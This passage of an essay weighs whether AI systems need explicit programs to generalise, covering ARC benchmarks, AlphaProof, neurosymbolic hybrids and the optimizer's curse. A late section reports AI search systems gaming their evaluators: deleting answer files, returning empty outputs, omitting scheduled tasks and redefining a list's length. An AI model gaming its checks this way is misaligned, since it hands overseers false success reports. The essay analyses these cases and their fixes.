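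Their case for exact learning is that the developers of a general-purpose system don't know which inputs it will receive, so they can't choose the right distribution to average over. They limit this argument to reasoning, where the rules define a correct answer for every well-formed input. In image or speech recognition, where only the data define what is correct, they accept that nobody can guarantee the right answer on every input. They still want systems that learn, since hand-written formal systems can't cope with the variety of ordinary language.

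Some of their evidence is out of date. They call frontier systems unfit for sound deduction because those systems failed at easy problems, though they grant that newer models often fix the reported failures. As Faisal notes, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes "unfit" hard to defend as a description of current systems. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a system can solve extremely hard problems and still fail at some easy ones.

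These experiments also compare networks with a perfect standard instead of another learner. People already know how to write code for column addition, so a fairer test would give the same short sums to a program search and check whether it finds that code.

### Networks that write programs

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested whether a network can find the right program when that program is unlike those it was trained to write. They generated all expressions with up to six operations on a single variable x (x × sin(x) has two), using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. The network received 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden expression and had to write an expression that reproduced them.

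Voigt and colleagues generated every program themselves, so they could measure how far a test program was from the training programs, both in its structure and in the shape of its graph. In one test, they arranged the programs by structure, trained the network on the 80 percent nearest the center, and tested whether it could write the other 20 percent. Performance dropped by more than 30 percent. In another test, training on programs that varied in both structure and behavior raised first-attempt success on unfamiliar mixtures of programs from about 10 to about 19 percent.

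Training with more computation helped too, but each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. If that number were 5, for example, gaining 20 points would take 10,000 times as much computation.

Extrapolation failures are at least easier to catch when a network proposes programs. A wrong expression, when run on the 1,000 inputs, will usually give the wrong output for some of them.

Voigt and colleagues conclude that getting past this limit requires better search. That is plausible, but they tested only networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much search would help.

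A 2025 experiment on ARC puzzles directly compared test-time fine-tuning with execution-guided program synthesis. Test-time fine-tuning adjusts a network's parameters on a puzzle's own examples before the network answers. In execution-guided program synthesis, a network builds a program step by step and receives the grid produced by the steps so far as input. When the solution required a new combination of operations, execution-guided synthesis did better than every other method tested. Fine-tuning seemed to work mainly by bringing out knowledge that the model already had but didn't otherwise use.

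This is the most direct evidence here that writing programs helps a learner go beyond its training. But it covers only one kind of novelty, new combinations of operations, which programming languages are designed to make easy to express.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 24 to 91 percent

ARC-AGI-2 was still hard for AI in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers' report on a contest with 1,455 teams, states that people with no special training could solve all of its puzzles. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, according to NVIDIA. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, and three other teams passed 85 percent.

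That score alone doesn't show whether Chen's system wrote programs, but Frieder describes a rival entry in detail. Its agents write and test programs, and it scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. It also used a language model of 176 billion parameters, which Frieder pruned and compressed to run on four graphics processors within twelve hours. The selected submission used weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component, hence "No Silver Bullets" in the title. This entry differs from NVARC in method, model and training, so its higher score can't be credited to the programs alone.

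Smaller systems make a more useful comparison because they rely less on knowledge from a large language model:

| System | How it finds an answer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairlySymbolic | Evolutionary search for symbolic programs | 27.5% | – |
| SOAR | Evolutionary search with a language model that learns from its own attempts | up to 52% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer | about 45% | about 8% |
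| Vakde's transformer | Small network trained from scratch at test time | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | Network trained on a single puzzle to describe it briefly | 20–34% | about 4% |

The first row comes from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which reports solving 110 of 400 public puzzles with two attempts per puzzle. The fourth comes from Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. ARC Prize lists the other three among its 2025 paper awards. The test conditions differed, so small gaps between rows mean little.

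On the first edition, two small networks that write no programs beat a purely symbolic search and scored fairly close to SOAR, which started from a pretrained language model. Programs look better on the second edition, where Case and Danger's AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles. But a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch in 2026 scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, slightly more than the 31.53 percent that AlexNot and NVARC scored together.

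CompressARC seeks the minimum description length, as much program search does, but it uses gradient descent on a network instead. A system can therefore favor short descriptions without searching through explicit programs.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of memory

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. A player receives no instructions and has to discover what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. The player can learn a rule only by taking actions to test it, and those actions count in the score.

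People could solve every game, but Noqta reports that the best model scored 0.37 percent at launch. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, though much of that rise came from a change in the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its actions to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The best scores differ a great deal:

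| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting, "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than the same model scored in the standard harness at its highest setting. Memory also helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it retained its reasoning and condensed the history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

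TNW also warns against comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, because the two models were tested in different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent, Astra scored 62.7 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 81.2 percent. Better models and better memory each account for a large part of the gain, and neither harness requires the model to write a program.

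Models fitted to data may also be building something like programs. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra built compact symbolic world models of unfamiliar games, writing the mechanics as logical rules and using its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan actions. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

Chollet's supporters can say that the model succeeded by finding explicit rules, as they predicted a capable system would have to. Furman's supporters can say that it was a trained network with no built-in program search. This result doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody tested the same model while preventing it from writing rules down.

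### Writing a game's rules as a program

Some harnesses do require the model to write a program. In the system that Zeng and colleagues built, which brought frontier models to about 99 percent on the public games, and in others like it, the model roughly does the following:

1. It takes a few actions and records what happens.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes the game.
3. It replays the recorded actions in the program and compares the predictions with the record.
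4. It corrects the program wherever they differ.
5. It tries out plans in the program, which uses no actions in the real game, and then carries out the most promising one.

Suppose a character starts at position 0 and the model presses "right" three times. The character moves to 1, then to 2, then stays at 2 because there is a wall. A program with the rule "right adds 1" predicts 3 after the third press, so the replay exposes the error. The model could correct it with the rule "right adds 1 unless a wall is in the way" or with "the position never exceeds 2". Both rules reproduce the record exactly. If the wall is at position 5 on the next level, the second rule will predict the wrong position from the third press onward.

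ARC Prize examined 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some, the agent completed an early level without learning a rule that carried over to later ones. In others, it applied an unsuitable idea from a familiar game.

The best evidence on whether the program itself helps comes from Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. Rodionov had previously built an agent that combined all three of these features, which left their separate contributions unclear. The new study adds them one at a time:

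- **Textual.** The agent describes the game's rules in words. It can still run short pieces of code when it wants to.
- **Executable.** The agent must also maintain a program that simulates the game.
- **Simplification.** The agent regularly receives a prompt to replace special cases in its program with more general rules.
- **Verification.** The agent also receives a fixed format for its program and tools that replay the record, and its program must reproduce every recorded observation exactly.

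Rodionov ran each version on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, 400 attempts in all. All four versions improved with the stronger model and with more effort, and these gains were often larger than the differences between versions. With GPT-5.5, the textual version beat the executable version at both levels of effort. Simplification improved on the executable version in all but the weakest of the four combinations of model and effort.

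The verification version came first in all four combinations, though sometimes narrowly, and used substantially more resources. If the versions were equally good and the four results independent, a particular version would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first every time. The results are not fully independent because all four combinations played the same games, but the pattern is probably not an accident. It suggests that a program helps mainly when the agent checks it against the evidence. However, the study can't separate the effect of checking from that of the fixed format and tools that came with it, and each combination played each game only once.

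The advantage of verification shrank with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest effort setting, both the verification and textual versions completed every public level, and the textual version used 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version still scored higher, and it completed every level at a lower effort setting too. So a checked program may partly substitute for a stronger model. Rodionov warns that these results concern only the public games, which ARC Prize designed as an easier demonstration set and which came out before GPT-5.6 Sol.

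An external memory can also serve many of the purposes of a simulator. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, has the agent keep its whole history in a log and retrieve only the relevant parts. In the research behind this design, it scored about as well as two specialized harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the 2026 contest's papers for a similar approach, in which a model uses code to search its complete record.

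Code is still important. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, or about 29 per game. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agents test guesses with short batches of actions, then save the confirmed rules, the guesses they have ruled out and any useful scripts in files. They scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Both systems use code where it is convenient, but neither depends on a complete simulation of the game.

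Requiring an agent to use particular tools can hurt its performance. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, had earlier won a milestone prize with an agent called The Duck. ARC Prize reports that The Duck was the only milestone winner that wrote code, while the other two chose an action each turn. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools lowered its scores, and credited its gains to better base models and models that could process images.

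These results suggest that models and memory account for most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. A program that the agent checks against its record adds a smaller benefit, which matters most when the model is weaker or has less time to reason.

### An experiment that would separate the positions

ARC tasks favor explicit programs because a designer built an exact rule into every puzzle and game. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the first edition's evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. Solving those evaluation puzzles therefore requires combining familiar concepts in new ways, which is a narrow form of extrapolation.

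Outside such puzzles, there may be no short rule to find. An assistant that handles complaints can't write an exact program for what will offend a customer, and it can't replay last week's conversation to see how the customer would have reacted to a different answer. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the ARC benchmarks to diagnose how a system adapts its reasoning, and specifically not to test alignment. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can quickly work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it is weak evidence about how the model will behave where nobody has written any rules.

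A better experiment would use one pretrained model throughout and hold the examples, memory and computation constant. The model would solve each task in three ways:

- **Direct answer.** It answers without writing a program.
- **Program, not run.** It writes a program and can read it, but has to work out the answer without running it.
- **Program, run.** It writes a program, and a computer runs the program to produce the answer.

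The benefit comes from exact execution if running the program is much more accurate than reading it, and from stating a rule if reading the program is already much more accurate than answering directly.

Half of the tasks, such as moving objects on a grid, would have short, exact rules. The other half, such as predicting how far real objects slide across different surfaces, would have no known short rule. Researchers would test on cases increasingly far from the examples. If the examples used grids with 10 cells a side, for instance, the tests would use grids with 20, 100 and 1,000. Researchers would also include questions that the examples don't settle, where the best response is to decline to answer.

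The positions predict different results. If Chollet is right, programs should stay accurate farther from the training data while a model's direct answers get worse, and stronger models shouldn't close the gap. If Furman is right, the gap should shrink as models improve, because their networks would already contain the programs they need. If every learner depends on a suitable inductive bias, programs should do better mainly when their language can express the rule briefly. That advantage should disappear when the language lacks an operation the rule needs, as it did when Rocha and colleagues removed sine.

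Rodionov's study comes closest to this design, but all four versions could run code, and nobody knows how far the games were from the models' training data, because AI companies rarely disclose those data in full. The experiment would therefore need a model whose training data are known, like the one in the study by Voigt and colleagues, but large enough to solve ARC puzzles.

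## Whether a symbolic checker makes up for a fitted component

In Rodionov's experiment, the agents that had to check their programs against the record did best. The most common hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs extends this checking by having an exact program accept or reject the answers that a trained network proposes. In another kind of hybrid, a network turns images or text into symbols, and a logic program reasons about them. Both contain a fitted function and an exact program, but they behave very differently when the fitted function is wrong.

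### How AlphaProof finds a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both code. People usually build a proof from tactics, small programs that each change what is left to prove. Lean's kernel, the core that everything else relies on, checks the finished proof.

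Suppose the task is to prove "Q and P" from the assumption "P and Q":

1. AlphaProof's network, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, receives the assumption and the goal as text. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps are left.
2. Lean runs each tactic. One offers the assumption itself as the proof, which fails because "P and Q" is not literally the goal, so AlphaProof discards it. Another splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P, which is valid.
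3. A tree search chooses where to continue. It favors tactics that the network rates highly and states that look close to a finished proof, but it also spends some time on tactics it has rarely tried.
4. Once no goals are left, the standard Lean program checks the whole proof again. A separate command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

The network can suggest an invalid tactic, or a valid one that leads to a dead end, such as replacing the goal with a stronger claim that is false. Its estimates can also send the search down the wrong branch. These errors waste time, but they don't make Lean accept a false theorem unless Lean itself has a bug. If the suggestions are bad enough, the search runs out of time and AlphaProof returns no proof, which amounts to abstaining.

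At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. On older IMO problems, it solved 75.7 percent in number theory and 20.3 percent in combinatorics. So it has weak areas like any fitted system, but in those areas it leaves problems unsolved instead of returning false proofs.

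Lean also helps AlphaProof by supplying new training data. For a hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. AlphaProof solved 43.7 percent of past IMO problems with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. Training on variants for the equivalent of 500 days on one chip raised that to 58.3 percent.

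This brings the training data closer to the problem, as well as filtering out bad answers. It is like measuring y near x = 10 before choosing between the line and the curve. But it works only where a checker can tell whether an answer is right without being given the right answer in advance.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Competition problems resemble earlier ones, so open research problems are a better test of extrapolation. Nobody had written down solutions to them for a model to train on. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 open problems.

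The best example from this work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes on the order of n³ multiplications. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. Volker Strassen lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known bound was about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a 111-page paper on November 24 proving that ω is exactly 9/4.

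One half of the result is a faster method, which OpenAI published in October. Several researchers have since proved this half independently, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it and gives an explicit algorithm. The other half is a proof that no method can be faster. If a faster one existed, it could be used to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, making them smaller than a separate proof allows.

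A system that could only repeat the expectations in its training text would presumably have aimed for 2, so this is good evidence that AI can go beyond its training data.

The Lean proof covers most of the result, but not every claim in the paper:

- **Checked in Lean.** The exponent is 9/4 over every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). This applies to programs that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, with each operation costing one unit. The formalization also covers related statements about rectangular matrices.
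- **Not checked in Lean.** The paper also allows division, and it gives a bound for each fixed size: at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,000 that is about 2.8 million. Over infinite fields, allowing division doesn't change the exponent, as Strassen showed in 1973.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of all 592 modules of the formal proof. The proof passed two checkers written in different programming languages, so it is much less likely to depend on a bug in either one.

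For many of the year's results, Lean was used only after the model had found the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of ten results from August, in which the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up as manuscripts, and the model then formalized them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the larger October release includes formalizations of "many" of the proofs, with more to follow. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Reservoir's *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* describes a smaller case, in which GPT-5.4 Pro wrote an informal proof about hypergraphs (networks whose links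 can join more than two points) and a Lean version followed.

| Result | How the proof arose | What Lean checked |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's three IMO proofs | Search inside Lean | The complete proofs |
| OpenAI's ten August results | A model's informal arguments | All ten, afterwards |
| OpenAI's October release | Mostly one prompt to one agent | Many of the proofs, not all |
| The hypergraph result | An informal proof by GPT-5.4 Pro | The lower bound, but not the matching upper bound |

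Some research systems work with Lean throughout. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, Aristotle and AxiomProver, that have formalized solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But if an OpenAI result still has no formalization, the model must have produced it without an exact checker accepting the finished proof. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that trained networks can reach new mathematics, but weaker evidence that checkers are responsible. Checkers may still have contributed during training, since Marra and colleagues point out that developers of frontier models use theorem provers and proof checkers as a source of training signals.

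Lean clearly adds a way to know which proofs to trust. Maier reports that OpenAI calls its collection "raw research data" and warns that proofs Lean hasn't checked may contain mistakes. OpenAI had already withdrawn three such papers in October, all in algebraic geometry, because of a sign error.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks a proof of the formal statement it is given, even if that statement differs from what its writer meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. The familiar identity a − b + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean. Mistakes that make a statement provable when it shouldn't be are more dangerous. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

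Such errors are common when a network translates the problems. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate 50 IMO problems and 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, into Lean. Their procedure included syntax checks, majority voting among several translations, and quick attempts to prove or disprove the translated statement. A panel of Lean experts still judged only 60 percent of the IMO translations and 64 percent of the Putnam translations correct, and only 33 percent of those for IMO combinatorics. People make these mistakes too, so the researchers tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, a public set of formal competition problems. For the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the Lean statements by hand.

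The translator produced about 80 million statements for AlphaProof's training, and its mistakes did little harm there because AlphaProof can still learn from trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. But the same mistake matters a great deal when someone wants the original problem solved.

In mathematics, a person can often catch the error, because the statement is much shorter than the proof. Maier found that the file stating the matrix multiplication theorem was short and readable. Part of the lower bound would be vacuously true if no circuit of moderate size could test a list for repeated words, so Go Check Yourself also proved that such circuits exist.

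Readers also have to compare the formal statement with what the developers announced. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof OpenAI published about the equations of fluid flow supports a narrower claim than the one it announced.

For most tasks outside mathematics and programming, nobody can write a formal statement for the checker to verify. There is no formal definition of a fair summary of a meeting, for example, or of a good reply to a grieving friend. Developers instead use an approximate checker, such as a set of tests or another trained network.

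The proposals an approximate checker accepts are most likely to be wrong where the network is extrapolating. Suppose one in a thousand of a network's proposals is right, and the checker accepts every right proposal but also one in 10,000 wrong ones. Out of a million proposals, it accepts 1,000 right ones and about 100 wrong ones, so about 9 percent of what it accepts is wrong. Far from the training data, perhaps only one proposal in a million is right. The checker then accepts one right proposal and about 100 wrong ones, even though its error rates haven't changed. The share of wrong proposals would be higher still if the search learned to exploit the checker's mistakes.

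### When the network supplies the symbols

In the reverse arrangement, the exact program runs after the network and has to use whatever the network outputs. DeepProbLog, for example, is a logic programming language that takes some of its probabilities from neural networks. One of its standard tasks is adding two handwritten digits.

Suppose the network gives the first image a 90 percent chance of being a 3 and 10 percent of being an 8. It gives the second an 80 percent chance of being a 4 and 20 percent of being a 9. The logic program goes through the combinations:

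- A total of 7 can only be 3 + 4, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- A total of 12 can be 3 + 9 or 8 + 4, so its probability is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.
- A total of 17 can only be 8 + 9, so its probability is 0.02.

This calculation is exact, given the network's probabilities. If someone writes a 1 that looks like a 7 and the network assigns a 99 percent probability to 7, the program will use that probability in the addition without correcting it.

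Rocha and colleagues derive a bound on how much such errors can grow in a chain of fitted stages. If each of 20 stages adds an error of 0.0001 and can double any error it receives, the final error can reach 0.0001 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 105. An exact stage adds no error but passes on any it receives. A checker does better because it can reject a bad candidate.

Marra and colleagues cite experiments in which training a network together with a symbolic component improved generalization from shorter to longer numbers in addition, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This presumably worked because the rules for carrying digits and moving disks stay the same as the problem gets larger, and each digit still looked like the digits in training. The benefit wouldn't extend to digits in unfamiliar handwriting.

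A network can also learn the wrong symbols even on its training data. Marra and colleagues give a version of the digit task with three images in each example. The network is trained without labels for the digits or their total, using only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

It is possible to work out exactly how ambiguous this task is. Let f(d) be the label that the network gives to images of the digit d, and suppose it always gives the same digit the same label. If the examples cover every sum up to 9, training requires that

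f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) whenever a + b is at most 9.

Setting a and b to 0 gives f(0) = 0. Every other digit is a sum of 1s, so f(d) = d × f(1). Since no label can exceed 9, f(9) = 9 × f(1) means that f(1) is either 0 or 1. So exactly two labelings fit, the correct one and the one that labels every digit 0. More examples of the same kind will never distinguish them, and a learner that favors simple functions will tend towards the wrong one, because it can output 0 without using the images.

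One correctly labeled image of any digit other than 0 would settle the matter. The original version of the task would also settle it, because it gives the actual total. If two images of a 3 come with a total of 6, each label has to be 3.

Researchers call this kind of mistake a reasoning shortcut. The driving system from the section on proofs, which classifies pedestrians as red lights, also makes it. In an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights, the system would classify a pedestrian as "red light, no pedestrian" and validly deduce that it can keep going.

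Developers can avoid many shortcuts by training the network directly on labeled examples of each symbol, or by letting users correct its symbols. Both take human work that training on final answers was supposed to avoid. A pretrained model can supply the labels, but Marra and colleagues warn that it may introduce errors of its own. Adding more rules narrows the symbols' possible meanings but may still leave unintended ones.

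### Which outputs inherit the network's limits

Rocha and colleagues give a "propagation rule" for predicting where a hybrid will fail. An output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. A network elsewhere in the system doesn't matter. To apply the rule, one can imagine swapping the network for a worse one and ask which outputs could change.

The totals depend on the digit reader even though the addition afterwards is exact, so a worse reader would change them. If engineers replaced AlphaProof's network with one that picks tactics at random, the system would prove very little, but every theorem it did prove would still follow from Lean's axioms. A proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on the network, though the network still determines which theorems AlphaProof proves and how long that takes.

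Rocha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to program search, where they say a network can propose or rank candidates without affecting what they call the extrapolation guarantee. This seems right about how the chosen program runs, but not about whether the search chose the right program. If a search tests candidates on the five points from the first section and stops at the first one that passes, the system predicts 10 at x = 10 when the network suggests y = x first, and 40.24 when it suggests the curve first. The computer runs either program exactly, but the prediction depends on which one the network suggests first.

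Rocha and colleagues accept that finding a rule is fallible even when running it is exact. They consider this an improvement because a wrong rule is wrong in the same way everywhere, so a person can inspect it and find the fault. That helps only if the person knows enough to recognize the curve as wrong. A search could reduce the network's influence by collecting every program that passes and choosing the shortest. But an exhaustive search is rarely feasible, and the answer would depend on the language used to measure length.

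A checker removes the dependence on the proposer only for the property it checks. A valid proof fully answers a question stated in Lean. But if a network translated that question from English, a correct answer to the English question still depends on the network's translation.

A shield like the one on the water tank's valve likewise enforces its rule without depending on the network that proposes actions. But a car's shield has to get the positions of pedestrians from a second network, so it still depends on that network to enforce its rule.

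## The failures that search and explicit reasoning bring

When a proof search uses Lean, Lean rejects any invalid proof. Most searches have no such checker. They score candidates with something only roughly accurate, such as a simulator, a set of tests or a trained network, and keep the one with the highest score. That candidate may have scored highest because it is good or because its score is wrong. The more candidates a search compares, the larger the error in the winner's score tends to be.

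### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that every plan available to a planner is worth exactly 0, and that its estimate of each plan is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For a plan chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which favors plans whose errors happen to be large and positive:

| Plans compared | Average estimate of the best-looking plan | True value |
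|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their remedy, explained in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Suppose the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. Errors and real differences then contribute equally to the variation in the estimates, so the planner should expect a plan with a high estimate to be worth only half that estimate. The best-looking of 1,000 plans will have an estimate of about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3, so the search was still worthwhile.

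Halving every estimate doesn't change which plan comes first. The correction affects the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the essay gives the example of ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random errors put their labels anywhere from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the accurately labeled box.

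*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that seem to help. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 point, and the test has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will appear to help about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the test overstates its effect by 1.53 points on average, so the system records an average gain of about half a point from a change that made it 1 point worse.

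Real scorers can also make rare but enormous errors. Suppose a bug in a simulator gives one plan in 10,000 an absurdly high score. A search over ten plans has a 0.1 percent chance of including such a plan. A search over a million plans will include about 100 of them and is practically certain to choose one, even though the bug would rarely affect a single prediction.

Even a scorer without an outright bug can lead a large search to a worse answer. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites work on systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer's score kept rising, but its quality on a more trustworthy measure peaked and then fell.

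### Exploited simulators and evaluators

These failures don't require a neural network. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes several from evolutionary searches over ordinary programs and designs. In one, the software repair system GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. In another experiment, one candidate program deleted the files that held the right answers, and every candidate then got a perfect score on the test.

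In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search produced a force large enough to overflow the simulator's arithmetic and register as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists had vetted their energy model, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After they corrected the model, the search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

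The energy model had worked for the arrangements that physicists normally study but was wrong for one that nobody had thought to try, which is an extrapolation failure in the scorer. The search made it possible to reach that arrangement without anyone supplying it.

More recent systems have language models write the candidate programs, and they exploit evaluators in much the same way. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three such systems 40 times each on a scheduling benchmark. A program had to order 300 transactions, in three batches of 100, so that they finished quickly. The evaluator checked for repeated transactions but not for missing ones. The highest-scoring program from one system scheduled one transaction per batch and left out the other 297. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 300 scored 4,386.

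Only two of that system's 40 runs found this trick. Researchers usually report one to three runs, and a sample that small would have included the trick between 5 and 15 percent of the time. Repeating a measurement corrects for random noise but not for a flaw in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues evaluated the best programs again to remove noise, and the trick still worked because the second evaluation had the same gap as the first.

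Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave 67 mathematical problems to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. But it also exploited checkers that tested only a limited number of points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them, so a checker that tests only whole numbers would accept it as always positive.

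*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, calls such exploits a frequent failure. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and redefined its "length." A second AI agent reviewed each experiment's setup and caught many common loopholes before the search began, but new ones still appeared.

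Developers can close a loophole once they notice it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for rules for choosing which parts of a long text a language model can drop from its working memory. One candidate scored very well because a change to its code made it keep everything. The researchers then had the evaluator check each output before scoring it and reject any that exceeded the limit on how much to keep.

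Fixing one loophole can also expose another. *PassNet* (2026) describes this happening three times on a benchmark for writing faster graphics-processor code. In one case, a program could pass by returning a block of memory without computing anything, because the memory still held data from an earlier calculation.

In an evolutionary search, a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring can also distort the rest of the search, because its inflated score makes it the preferred parent and its descendants take over the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper in which a separate agent reads each successful program and removes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. That agent is a trained network too, so it can miss an unfamiliar exploit.

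### Planning over a learned world model

In the scheduling benchmark, the evaluator ran each program and measured the result. An agent in the physical world often can't try an action first, so it needs a model that predicts what the action will do. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed a design built around such a model in a 2022 position paper. It works roughly like this:

1. A perception network turns what the sensors report into a description of the current situation.
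2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A learned world model predicts the situations that would follow.
4. A cost function scores those situations, and the planner adjusts the actions to lower the total cost.
5. The agent carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

LeCun argues that people can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know how objects move, whereas a system that only learns which action to take in each situation needs far more practice. Changing a planner's cost function can give it a new task without retraining the whole system. LeCun would also keep part of the cost function fixed, so that learning can't remove a safety rule. The world model would predict an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel, so it could ignore irrelevant details such as moving leaves.

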